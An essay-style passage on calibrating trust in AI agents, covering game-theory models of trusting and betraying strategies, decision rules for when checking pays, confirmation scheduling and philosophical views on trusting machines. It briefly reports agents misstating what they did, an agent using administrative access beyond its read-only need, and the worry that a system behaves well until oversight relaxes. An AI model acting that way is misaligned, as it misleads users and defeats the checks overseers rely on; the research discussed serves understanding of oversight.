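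Repetition gives the players a reason to cooperate, since each can respond to a defection in one round by defecting in the next. The best-known strategy that does this is Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments for strategies in this game. For the threat to work, the players must not know which round is the last. If they did, neither would have a reason to cooperate in that round, and therefore neither would in the round before. In the model, each round leads to another with probability w, so a relationship lasts r = 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. The default of 50 rounds corresponds to w = 0.98.

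A Tit-for-Tat player has to check what the other side did, so an amount ε is deducted from its score in every round. By default, ε is 0.25, a quarter of what a round of mutual cooperation is worth. Players who always cooperate or always defect lose no points this way, since they ignore what the other side does.

The model's trusting cooperator (TUC) begins as a Tit-for-Tat player and checks every round. It counts the other side's cooperative moves and subtracts the defections. When the difference reaches the trust threshold θ (3 by default), it starts to cooperate without checking every round. It still checks each later round with probability p (0.25 by default). If it finds a defection, it goes back to Tit-for-Tat permanently.

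The betrayer, or TUD, is a strategy designed to exploit this one. It cooperates until it reaches the trust threshold and then defects in every round. A sales agent of this type would give a new customer three honest recommendations, then push extra warranties every time after that.

In these terms, Taddeo's careful bank customer is a trusting cooperator. Her careless customer always cooperates, so he is safe only while his bank is honest.

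### What trust saves and what it risks

Han and colleagues published how common each strategy becomes, but not what it earns against each of the others. The payoffs in this worked example are new calculations using the model's formulas and default values.

Two Tit-for-Tat players cooperate throughout and check in every round. Each check takes 0.25 off a player's payoff, so each earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 a round. Two trusting cooperators also cooperate throughout, but each checks only in the first three rounds and in about 12 of the remaining 47 (0.25 × 47 = 11.75). Each therefore averages 1 − (14.75 × 0.25)/50, or about 0.93 a round.

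When a betrayer meets a trusting cooperator, it earns 0.75 in each of the three honest rounds, because it is also checking. It then takes 2 a round until a check catches it. The expected number of exploited rounds is

(1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)) / p,

which comes to almost exactly 4 when p = 0.25. After that both sides defect, and the betrayer earns nothing more. Its average over the whole relationship is (3 × 0.75 + 4 × 2)/50, or about 0.21.

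| Average payoff per round to: | against Tit-for-Tat | against a trusting cooperator | against a betrayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.21 |
| Trusting cooperator | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Betrayer | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Betrayal is a poor choice here because an honest partner of the same trusting cooperator earns more than four times as much. But this advantage depends on how often the truster still checks. If she checks only one round in 25 (p = 0.04), the betrayer exploits her for about 21 rounds and averages 0.90. At that rate of checking, two trusters earn 0.98 each, so honesty earns only slightly more than betrayal.

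The table also shows how little a careful truster can lose. Over 50 rounds, she ends up about 9 points ahead of a Tit-for-Tat player if her partner is honest, and only 2 points behind if her partner is a betrayer. With these scores, she does better by trusting unless more than about four in five of the agents she might meet are betrayers.

That changes quickly as the stakes rise. Suppose every payoff is ten times as large and a check still deducts 0.25 points. Trusting an honest partner still saves about 9 points, because the saving comes only from checking less. The extra loss to a betrayer grows from 2 points to 29, so trusting is now the better choice only if fewer than about 23% of agents are betrayers. If the payoffs are a hundred times as large, the limit is about 3%. Someone who lets an agent choose her novels without looking may therefore be right to check its mortgage advice line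 by line, even if she thinks it equally honest about both.

### Which strategies spread

These payoffs do not settle how people would end up behaving, because how well a strategy does depends on what everyone else is doing. Han and colleagues place 100 players in a population where they copy one another. When player A compares herself with player B, she adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

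where f_A and f_B are their average payoffs and β sets how much the difference matters. At β = 0, she tosses a coin. The default of 0.1 is only a little more decisive. A Tit-for-Tat player who looks at a truster earning 0.18 more per round would copy her with a probability of about 0.504. Such small advantages add up over many comparisons, but luck plays a large part.

The model assumes that players so rarely try a strategy nobody else is using that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. A strategy's frequency is then the share of time during which the whole population uses it.

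When checking doesn't reduce a player's payoff (ε = 0), the population usually consists entirely of Tit-for-Tat players or entirely of trusting players. As ε rises, Tit-for-Tat quickly becomes rare, and the trusting cooperator is the most common strategy for ε from 0 to about 0.3. When ε is high, players who always defect take over. Even so, adding the trusting and betraying strategies to the model increases cooperation at every value of ε that Han and colleagues tried.

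The payoffs help explain why defectors win when checking uses up much of what cooperation earns. Two trusters still earn 0.71 a round when a check uses up as much as a round of cooperation is worth (ε = 1). But a truster who meets a player who always defects loses 1 in the first round, then loses ε to a check in every round and earns nothing back. By the same arithmetic as before, trusters need to make up about 23% of the population to out-earn constant defectors at ε = 0.25, and about 60% at ε = 1. Trust would still work well in a population of trusters, but it can hardly become established where trusters are rare.

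Han and colleagues also varied the stakes. In relationships of 20 rounds, constant defection is most common when the payoffs are a tenth of their default size, because checking then costs more than cooperation is worth. Trusting cooperators do best at moderate stakes. When the payoffs are a thousand times the default, they almost vanish and betrayers dominate, because 20 rounds of mutual cooperation cannot easily make up for one successful betrayal. In longer relationships, trust remains the most common strategy at much higher stakes, because the honest rounds outweigh the few that a betrayer can exploit. The researchers ask whether people would trust a chatbot with a deal worth millions, and their results suggest that people would do so only in a long relationship, if at all.

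They also found that an intermediate p is best whenever checking lowers a player's payoff. A truster who checks too often loses nearly as much to checking as a Tit-for-Tat player, and one who checks too rarely takes a long time to catch a betrayer. When checks lower payoffs only slightly and trusters hardly ever make them, the population cooperates less than it would if nobody used trust. Betrayers thrive on these trusters, whereas Tit-for-Tat players would have caught them at once.

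A simplified calculation shows what the best p depends on. Suppose a fixed share q of agents are betrayers. With an honest agent, the later checks cost the user about ε(r − θ)p. With a betrayer, she faces about 1/p exploited rounds, and each costs her 1 − ε more than a round spent checking an agent that she already knows to be bad. The total is smallest when

p ≈ √( q(1 − ε) / ((1 − q) ε (r − θ)) ).

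At the default cost and length, a user who thinks one in ten agents is a betrayer should check an agent about 8% of the time once it has earned her trust. The model's default rate of 25% would suit a user who thought half of all agents were betrayers. Unlike Han and colleagues' model, this formula doesn't account for how agents respond to users' checking. If users checked less because most agents were honest, betrayal would become more profitable.

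More cooperation in the model does not always mean that users are better off. In the short relationships with very high stakes, adding the new strategies increases cooperation even though trusters have almost disappeared. This happens because betrayers cooperate for three rounds before they defect, unlike players who always defect. Similarly, a shopper can end up worse off if an agent makes three honest recommendations only to win her trust for an expensive fourth.

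### Games with less temptation, and honest mistakes

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's side always gains by cheating. This fits a sales agent on commission, but the company behind a route planner may have no reason to send drivers the long way round. Han and colleagues suggested that other games might describe such an assistant better, and Perret and colleagues later studied two of them.

The Snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together. Neither gains by letting the other down, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. With R = 1 and P = 0, the sucker's payoff S is above 0 in the Snowdrift game, and the temptation T is below 1 in the Stag Hunt.

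Perret and colleagues found that trusting cooperators are common in all three games. These players increase cooperation greatly where the temptation to defect is high, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only slightly in the Stag Hunt. In the Stag Hunt, conditional players mainly help to establish cooperation, after which players who cooperate without ever checking earn the full reward and avoid the effort of checking. The researchers infer that making checks easier would increase cooperation less in such situations.

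In this model, with some mistakes allowed, lowering p from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If this result carries over to people, the right amount of checking depends on the agent's incentives as well as its record. For example, a driver can check a route planner less if its maker gains nothing from a detour. If the maker starts selling detours past certain shops, she has reason to check more, but she may not know about the change.

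The same paper gives a further argument for trust that does not depend on the cost of checking. Agents make honest mistakes, as Air Canada's chatbot did. Perret and colleagues model such mistakes by giving every player a small chance of doing the opposite of what it intends. A Tit-for-Tat player notices every slip and retaliates. The other player may then retaliate too, so one accident can stop them cooperating for many rounds. A trusting cooperator misses most slips, so cooperation continues.

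Take an honest partner who slips in 2% of rounds. Over 50 rounds, a player who checks every time has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one slip. One who checks the first three rounds and a quarter of the rest has about a 26% chance. (These percentages are again fresh arithmetic from the model's defaults.)

As players make more errors, there are fewer trusting cooperators and more constant defectors, but trust is still fairly common when players err in 5% of rounds. Error rates of up to 10% do not reduce trust's benefit to cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that benefit is largest at an error rate of about 2% to 3%. In the Stag Hunt, trust adds little when players make no errors, but it does increase cooperation when they make some.

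This is a good argument against dropping an agent at its first mistake, but a weaker one for not checking, because a user could check, see the mistake and forgive it. In the model, however, the trusting cooperator must retaliate against any mistake it finds. The model also leaves out that a user who notices a mistake can often fix it. Every mistake in the model does the same small amount of harm and is over by the next round. A real mistake can do far more, as Claude's attempt to publish an internal report could have done if an automated check had not stopped it.

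### Does the model describe users?

Han and colleagues cite research in which people apply the same social habits to a computer that they apply to a person in the same situation. Predictions about how customers treat human sellers could therefore also apply to software that sells on a company's behalf. The researchers present their results as hypotheses to test in experiments, not as findings about actual users, and several of the model's assumptions are a poor fit for a customer and a shop.

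In the model, both sides draw on the same strategies and copy one another. But a shopper who sees a chatbot profit from upselling cannot take up upselling herself. Shoppers and providers each learn from their own group, so the two groups may drift in different directions. Checking also takes one side more effort than the other. A shop can record nearly everything its customers do on its site with almost no effort, while a customer may need a whole evening to find out why the agent chose a product. Perret and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling the AI agents as a separate population, which could check with less effort and predict when people will trust them. Models of users and providers now treat the two as separate populations.

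The betrayer also knows exactly when to betray the truster, because both have the same threshold. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for trust. They note that in practice a provider would have to spend resources to learn a customer's threshold, and they advise customers to avoid disclosing information that reveals it.

Part of this reply is reasonable. An agent that plans to betray a customer will be caught if it underestimates how long she will check everything, and will serve her honestly for longer than it needed to if it overestimates. But it is hard for her to hide when she stops checking if she checks on the provider's own site. If she asks the chatbot for a comparison table before each of her first five purchases and never again, the provider can see that in its logs. She would do better to compare prices somewhere else, at times the provider cannot predict.

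Perret and colleagues point out a similar worry in AI safety, where the developer does the checking. Researchers fear that a system could behave well in training, then pursue other goals once its developers relax their oversight. Here the cost of checking is the cost of auditing the system, and the developer has to hide when it begins to trust the system.

Both papers also assume that a check always reveals the truth, but most readers in the e-book experiment noticed nothing even with the whole conversation in front of them. If a customer checks a quarter of the recommendations she gets but recognises a bad one only one time in five, her effective p is 0.05. A betrayer can then expect to exploit her for about 18 rounds instead of 4. The first three recommendations, which earned her trust, may also have been dishonest.

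The model's betrayer is also rather clumsy, because it defects in every round once it has won trust. If a provider instead slanted one recommendation in ten, a truster with the default settings would have only a 2.5% chance of catching it in each round. Even if it earned nothing after being caught, the provider would average about 0.66 a round, three times as much as the model's betrayer. That is still less than the 0.93 from honest trade, so the case for trust holds, but by a much smaller margin.

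Once a truster catches a partner defecting, she never trusts that partner again. Perret and colleagues accept that people do rebuild trust, and that allowing for this could produce more cooperation over the long run. It could also give betrayers a second chance. They doubt that a betrayer would gain much from this, since winning back trust would take a long period of cooperation. They also expect that trusters might respond by raising their threshold and checking more often.

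The least realistic assumption may be that a cheated user cannot leave. In the worked example, the truster gains 2.25 points in the three honest rounds and loses 4 in the exploited ones. She then returns to Tit-for-Tat and loses 0.25 points a round by checking an agent she already knows is cheating. Over the remaining 43 rounds she loses 10.75 points this way, well over twice what she lost in the exploited rounds, which brings her total to −12.5. If she had left when she discovered the cheating, her total would have been −1.75.

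Trust would do better in the model if the truster could leave, especially where checks reduce her payoff the most. A truster who met a constant defector would bear only the losses from one round and one check. At ε = 1, trusters would then need to make up only about 6% of the population to out-earn constant defectors, compared with 60% when they cannot leave. However, a defector whose victim leaves can look for another, and the model would have to include that too. It would also have to include a better provider for the truster to go to. A customer who finds that her bank's assistant steers her towards the bank's own products may discover that every other bank's assistant does the same.

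### Advice for designers

Neither paper tells designers to persuade users to check less. Han and colleagues want verifying an agent's actions to take little effort compared with what is at stake, so that long trusting relationships can develop. They suggest making the agent's activities transparent either to users or to expert auditors who follow a professional code of ethics. They add that designers should consider how important the business is, which follows from how trust collapses in short dealings with very high stakes.

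A user should check more often when the cost of a check falls, according to the formula for the best p. Suppose one agent in ten is a betrayer and a redesign cuts that cost from 0.25 to 0.05. Once she trusts the agent, her best rate of checking rises from about 8% to about 21%, and she is safer because a betrayer can expect to exploit her for about 5 rounds instead of 12. Because trust is defined as reduced checking, she also trusts the agent less than before, so a provider that measured its success by how rarely customers checked would count the improvement as a failure.

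## The case for equipping users to check what matters

A provider that judges its agent by how rarely customers check it will want them to check less, whether or not the agent deserves that trust. Engineers who study autopilots and factory controls have long recommended a different goal. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) advises designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

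People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. A designer can also raise trust without making a product better. In a survey of over 1,400 people that Lee and See cite, a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as a quick response, a street address and photographs of the organisation. Visitors can't use any of these to judge whether the site's information is right.

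The goal is not to make users suspicious of everything an agent does. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting to what a system can and cannot do, though they say this needs more research.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable, and reliance as what she then does. They distinguish the two because someone may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Perret and colleagues define trust by behaviour, but a designer can use either definition because the aim in both cases is for users to rely on the agent as much as its actual reliability warrants.

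A user's trust can be right on average and still wrong for particular tasks. Suppose an assistant books trains almost perfectly but often confuses time zones when it arranges calls abroad. A user who gives every task the same quick glance may be well calibrated overall, yet she wastes effort checking the trains and misses errors in the call times. Lee and See call for specificity, meaning that her reliance should differ between functions and change with the situation. They also want good resolution, meaning that a large change in the agent's capability produces a large change in her reliance.

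*From Process to Evidence* (2026), which applies these ideas to lawyers who use AI, measures reliance by how often the user accepts correct output and how often she catches incorrect output. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a user who accepts everything scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. She will get good results, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues that this is mere compliance, since she has not told good advice from bad. Experiments can easily miss this distinction. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers often measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions.

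If the two rates were taken literally, users would have to catch every error, which no busy person could do. Lee and See mention a more forgiving standard from the psychologist Neville Moray: a person monitors well if she balances the effort of monitoring against the probability of a failure. She will then miss some errors because finding them would take more time than they are worth.

### When a check pays

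The same idea gives a rule for a single output. A check pays when

probability of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check (ε).

Suppose an assistant fills in expense claims and gets 2% of them wrong. A wrong claim takes 60 minutes to sort out later, and checking claims beforehand would catch 80% of the errors. Each check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.96 minutes, or about 58 seconds, so a 30-second check is worthwhile but a five-minute one is not. If a wrong claim took ten hours to sort out, a check of up to 9.6 minutes would be worthwhile. If it took 60 minutes but the check caught only 20% of errors, the limit would be about 14 seconds.

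*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a similar calculation on an AI model that reviewed drafts by another AI. In the test's setup, checking every line took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted 600, so a full check was worthwhile whenever more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. When the researchers told the reviewer that the error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three cases out of four. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of cases. It checked more as the risk rose, as the rule recommends, but it used partial checks too little. The researchers note that the results don't show how people would behave.

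A check is also useful only if it could change what the user does. A shopper who will buy the only kettle in stock whatever she finds out has no reason to research it. Even when a check could change the decision, the benefit may be too small to justify it. In one scenario from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), an archive team could test an inexperienced source at a cost of 0.30, but the result would reduce its expected loss by only 0.046. Six of the seven language models in the study chose to test the source anyway. Skipping the test was the better choice in 32 of the study's 74 scenarios.

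Checking an agent is also pointless if it is wrong so often that users do better to ignore it. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) shows that readers of scientific papers do best to ignore a paper below a certain level of reliability, trust it above a higher level, and verify it only in between. If verifying takes enough effort, that middle range disappears. *The Checking Problem* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for companies. An AI tool that copies figures out of documents can pay for itself even if someone checks every figure, because checking takes much less time than copying. But in work that depends on judgement, checking a decision may take nearly as long as making it.

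Designers can change each part of the rule. They can make a check quicker or more likely to find an error, tell users where errors are likely, or limit the damage from errors that nobody catches.

### Making a check quicker

A chatbot can place a link beside each claim that leads to the passage supporting it. A traveller who doubts one sentence about baggage allowances can then open one page instead of researching the whole answer. The link helps only if the passage supports the claim and the traveller reads it. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) cites an audit of four early AI search engines in which the sources fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied.

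An assistant that acts on the user's behalf can keep a log, which should record what happened rather than what the agent set out to do. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) observed people supervising commercial agents and found that the most common error was a mismatch between the agent's intended action and the result. In one trip booking, the list of actions included a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. On a shopping task, the agent reported adding items that were missing from the final basket. A receipt or a picture of the final basket would reveal both errors, while a summary in the agent's own words could hide them.

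Previews let the user judge a result before it takes effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the preview should suit the task and the person. If an agent writes a web page, the user should see the page rather than the code. If it cleans a dataset, she may need a short note on how it handled missing values. A shopping assistant could show the seller, the total price and the delivery date before it pays. Wang and colleagues also warn that when an AI writes both a program and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. The user must then check whether the tests reflect what she wanted.

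A comparison table can let users check much of what matters in a recommender's suggestions, as the flight experiment in *Just Ask for a Table* showed. A travel site could show the table by default, so that shoppers who would not have asked for it can compare prices at a glance.

Lee and See add that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes serve people better than a complex one. A route planner that always takes the motorway unless there is a queue will be a few minutes slower than a more complex one, but a driver can tell in seconds whether its route is odd.

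### Telling users where errors are likely

An average error rate can lead users to check nothing at all. Suppose that checking a claim from the assistant with the 2% error rate takes two minutes. The check is worth only 58 seconds on average, so a user who knows only the average has no reason to make it. But suppose that one claim in ten involves foreign currency, and that the assistant gets 11% of those wrong and only 1% of the rest. The average is still 2%, but checking a foreign-currency claim is now worth 0.11 × 0.8 × 60, or about 5.3 minutes, while checking any other is worth less than 30 seconds. Over 100 claims, a user who knows this can check only the ten foreign-currency claims and expect to save about 33 minutes, after subtracting the time spent checking.

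Lee and See recommend showing users how a system's past performance depends on the situation. In one study they describe, pilots who knew that a tool for predicting aircraft movements was not completely reliable divided their attention better between its predictions and the raw data. Other experiments found that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, which people can expect and work around.

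The agent can also state how sure it is. A chatbot could mark the two figures in an answer that it could not confirm, and a film recommender could say that it has little to go on because the customer has rated only three documentaries. Such statements help only if they are accurate: about nine in ten of the answers an agent calls 90% certain should turn out to be right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents' assessments of their own confidence can still be poorly calibrated. It suggests that figures from repeated testing, such as how consistently an agent completes the same task, might guide users better, and calls for studies to find out. *The Checking Problem* recommends that companies trying out a tool do a simple version of this by running the same input three times and seeing whether the results agree. Disagreement is a clear reason to look closer, though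 results that agree can still be wrong because an agent can make the same mistake every time.

### Limiting what an error can do

If the user can reverse an action in five minutes instead of an hour, checking the expense claim is worth about 5 seconds of her time instead of 58. She can sensibly stop checking most claims, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before. Other systems can also make actions easier to reverse. A chatbot that edits a document can keep the earlier version, a recommender can let a customer delete the evening's viewing that filled her feed with horror films, and a shop can accept returns.

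Undo works only if she notices the error in time, and some actions cannot be undone. Wang and colleagues point out that if a smart-home agent unlocks the front door by mistake, nobody can revert the consequences the way a programmer reverts a change to code. A spending limit works even if she doesn't notice the error. If she gives an assistant a card with a limit of $50 a week, it cannot lose more than that, whether it misreads her request or follows a seller's instructions. It can still waste $50 every week, so she still needs to check the statement occasionally.

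Permissions can also grow in stages. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority separately for each kind of action, based on its record with that kind. In her system, agents may restart services without asking but must get confirmation every time before deleting a branch of code. A household assistant might start by drafting emails and later send routine replies, but still need approval for every payment to a new recipient. Under such a scheme, the agent at Anthropic that needed read-only access to billing records could not have used a role with administrative control.

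It is hard to say how good an agent's record should be before it gets more authority. Jarmak found one practitioner who proposed giving it more once users approve about 95% of actions unchanged, but who did not base the figure on measurement. Small samples can mislead, because an agent that fails occasionally can easily complete 50 tasks without an error. When failures are rare and serious, a user may never see enough cases to be confident, so Jarmak permanently requires human approval for irreversible actions with wide effects.

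An approval step must also be able to stop the action. Jarmak built a queue in which agents had to wait for a person's decision, but an audit later found that some scripts went ahead when a required component was missing. Her system could report that approval existed while actions bypassed the person who was supposed to give it.

### Where to confirm in a long task

When an agent carries out a task of a dozen steps, the user also has to decide when to check its work. Most agents run to the end and then present the result, so a mistake at step 2 may waste much of the work that follows. But a user who approves every step saves little compared with doing the job herself.

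Zhou and colleagues developed a model to find a schedule between these extremes. They first observed eight people using three commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel in New York and cooking onion soup in the video game Overcooked. Seven were unhappy with seeing only the final result. Participants usually dealt with errors in four stages. They looked at the result to confirm it, and if it seemed wrong, they went through the history from the beginning to diagnose the error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work. Participants reached the diagnosis stage in 35 of the 40 trials and the correction stage in 33. In five trials, they failed to identify an error even though they could see the agent's history.

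The model turns this pattern into four assumptions:

- Each result is clearly right or wrong. This excludes cases like a hotel that costs slightly more but has better transport links.
- The user does not know the task well, so she has to go through the steps in order. Two experienced Overcooked players skipped straight to the likely trouble spots, which the model does not allow for.
- An error spoils every step after it until someone corrects it.
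- Once the user has confirmed a step, she can treat all earlier steps as correct.

Suppose she has confirmed everything up to step i and will look next at step j. The model adds up the time she can expect to spend from then on. She always spends some time confirming step j. If it is right, she continues from there. If it is wrong, she inspects the steps after i one by one until she finds the first bad one, step m. She explains the correction, waits for the agent to redo steps m to j, and continues from the last good step, m − 1. If the agent gets each step right with probability a, the chance that its first error comes at step m is

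a^(m − i − 1) × (1 − a).

The model weights each possible location of the error by this chance and adds the results. The scheduling program works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a confirmation. It finds the best next stop from the second-to-last step, then from the step before that, and so on. If an error sends the user back to an earlier step, the program has already computed the best next stop from there.

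Zhou and colleagues' settings for one simulated image-editing task show the trade-off. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3, redoing a step takes 10, and the agent gets 91% of steps right. Suppose the user has confirmed step 4 and the agent makes an error at step 6. If she looks at step 8, the agent has to redo three steps. If she waits until step 12, it has to redo seven, which takes 40 seconds longer. Steps 5 to 8 contain an error about 31% of the time, so looking at step 8 saves nearly 13 seconds of redoing on average and costs at most 10. (The averages are new arithmetic from the published settings.)

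In their simulations of a 16-step task, an agent that got at most 70% of steps right needed a confirmation after nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of confirmations dropped quickly, and at 99% only the final one remained. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the model placed more confirmations there. It placed confirmations further apart when confirming took longer, or when finding and redoing errors took less time.

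The researchers then tested the schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent with planted errors on all three kinds of task, both with the model's schedule of confirmations and with a single confirmation at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5%.

| Task | Steps | Chance that a step is right | Time saved |
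|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

The extra confirmations saved time mainly when the error came early. They cut task time by about 29% when the error was near the start and about 2% when it was in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when it was near the end. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there was less to review. They preferred the model's schedule by 39 to 7, with two undecided.

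The 13.5% probably overstates what users would save on average, because every pair of trials behind it had a planted error. At the accuracies in the table, the agent would complete about a third of tasks without an error, and extra confirmations in those tasks only take up time. The 15-minute sessions were also too short to show whether people would tire of confirming. Participants compared the model only with a single confirmation at the end. Zhou and colleagues simulated confirmations at random points, and their schedule did slightly better than the best random one, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the model.

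Checking the plan before the agent starts makes sense because early errors waste the most work. Zhou and colleagues suggest this because early errors often come from poorly communicated goals. Wang and colleagues would place later checks where the agent chooses between alternatives or commits to something, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. The placement of checks can matter more than their frequency, even when a machine does the checking. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved slightly more problems when 4% of its steps were checked, all near the end, than when 21% were checked at regular intervals.

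The model minimises only time. It would let an agent that gets 99% of steps right run to the end, even if one step sends an email to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose mandatory confirmations for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The decision rule usually leads to the same result, because a large enough loss justifies a check even when an error is unlikely.

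### Unknown error rates and unwelcome motives

Users may not know all the numbers the rule requires, but they don't need the agent's exact error rate. They only need to know whether it is above or below the break-even rate. For a two-minute check that finds 80% of errors and avoids an hour of rework for each one it finds, that rate is 2 / (0.8 × 60), or about 4.2%. A user will soon notice that an agent is above this rate if it gets one claim in five wrong, and if the true rate is close to 4.2%, she loses little by guessing wrong.

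Zerhoudi simulated users who begin without this knowledge and learn from experience. The 200 simulated users read lists of answers by people and by ChatGPT, and chose to accept, verify or discard each one based on their trust in that type of source, their remaining energy and the stakes. They verified 34.5% of the answers and scored 0.122 for bad decisions on high-stakes questions, compared with 0.171 for users who accepted everything. Users with unlimited energy verified 70.2% and did about four percentage points better than those with limited energy. However, Zerhoudi assumes that each check is correct 80% of the time, and that users get some feedback even on answers they accept without checking, whereas people often get none.

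Checking only suspicious cases also gives a misleading estimate of how often an AI is wrong. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) compared two procedures for reviewing AI output and found that counting their shared mistakes required checking the cases where they agreed. Likewise, someone who asks two chatbots and looks further only when their answers differ will miss the mistakes both make. Jarmak advises companies to sample the cases that their monitoring did not flag, especially those where they expect the monitoring to fail. A user can do the same on a small scale by occasionally checking an answer that looks fine.

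Checking a few claims in a long answer and finding no errors may be weak evidence that the whole answer is correct. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) examines how adding true claims to a text changes how informative such a check is. If an answer contains 20 claims and one is false, a reader who checks five at random has a 25% chance of picking the false one. If the chatbot adds 80 true claims, her chance falls to 5%. The longer answer has a lower error rate, but passing the same check is weaker evidence that it contains no errors.

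Bad motives are harder to catch than honest mistakes. A mistake can turn up anywhere, but a provider that wants to steer its customers can leave alone the purchases they are likely to check. Suppose a shopper makes 100 purchases a year through an agent and checks the 20 most expensive. The provider can slant ten of the other 80. Her checks will find none of them, so she will trust the agent more. Lee and See draw a similar distinction. They cite research in which sabotage affected people's trust differently from hardware or software failures, and they suggest that some systems should help users tell hostile interference from ordinary faults.

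But she can often guess where a bad motive would affect the agent's advice. If a shop earns more from extended warranties, she should assume a higher chance of bad advice about them, just as she would assume a higher chance of mistakes in expense claims that involve foreign currency. She should also choose some of her checks at random. If she uses five of her 20 checks on random purchases from the other 80, she has about an even chance of checking at least one of the ten slanted ones. Limits on the agent's authority protect against bad motives as well as mistakes, if someone other than the provider enforces them. A spending cap set by her bank will hold even if the shop wants her to spend more.

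This reply depends on her recognising a slanted recommendation when she checks it. The laptop buyer whose assistant never asked about weight could hardly have recognised one, and most readers in the e-book experiment did not. Under the rule, a check that cannot find the problem has no value, however much is at stake and however little time it takes.

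## The case for moving the burden off the user

The best reason to give the checking to someone other than the user is that people with more access can detect problems that no user could detect from her own conversation. A laptop buyer whose assistant never asked about weight could check every answer it gave her and find nothing wrong. But someone with the platform's logs could compare thousands of conversations and find that the assistant kept asking about the sponsored laptop's strengths.

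Moving the checking to an outside examiner would also save work. If a million customers each spent two minutes a month checking the same agent, they would spend about 33,000 hours in total, mostly repeating checks that others had already done. An examiner could learn more in a fraction of that time. In the e-book experiment, a reader facing the chatbot that hid its intent would have needed about 27 purchases to gather strong evidence of steering, even if she could look up the sponsors. An examiner could look at 100 customers' choices at once. About 41 of those customers would pick a sponsored title with the secretive chatbot, compared with about 20, give or take 4, without steering.

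### Can a machine betray anyone?

Some philosophers argue that users should not trust agents, because trust belongs to the people behind them. They start from Annette Baier's 1986 distinction between trusting and merely relying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that someone whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed but has not been betrayed. In Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, a lecturer notices that a colleague walks past her door just before noon every day and starts using this as her signal to leave for class. If he stays home one day, she has no complaint against him, though she would if he had promised to knock.

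*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses this distinction to argue against a European Commission expert group, which had said that people can and should trust AI. On what Ryan calls the rational account, trust is only a prediction that someone will do what is expected. An AI system can meet that standard, but he thinks this account describes reliance rather than trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him while the sanctions last, but they have no reason to trust him. For Ryan, the trusted party must either feel goodwill towards the person who trusts it or be morally responsible for keeping a commitment. Current AI has no feelings that could amount to goodwill, and nobody can hold it morally responsible for breaking a commitment.

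In Ryan's view, someone who buys through eBay therefore relies on the site's algorithms but can trust only the company and its employees. Other philosophers also think people can trust companies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* cites Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that people can only rely on machinery but can trust a firm, because a firm has something like a will. By Ryan's standard, the trusting cooperator in Han and colleagues' model doesn't trust anyone, since its choices depend only on the other side's record.

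Ryan worries that calling a machine trustworthy lets its maker avoid responsibility. He discusses Andreas Matthias's argument that blaming designers for what a learning system does would be unfair, because they no longer fully control it. Ryan replies that someone has to answer for the harm. If a fault in a self-driving car's decision system caused a crash, nobody would accept the manufacturer's excuse that the car had acted independently. If this responsibility makes companies slower to release products, he thinks that is right.

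The argument depends heavily on the word "betray". Ryan discusses a story by Herman Tavani about a robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light when Tavani's wife urgently needs a hospital. Tavani feels let down by the robot but admits it would be unfair to accuse it of betrayal. Ryan concludes that Tavani misplaced his trust. But Baier's test was whether trust could be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers have ignored the second half. If feeling let down is enough, Tavani's relationship with his chauffeur could count as trust.

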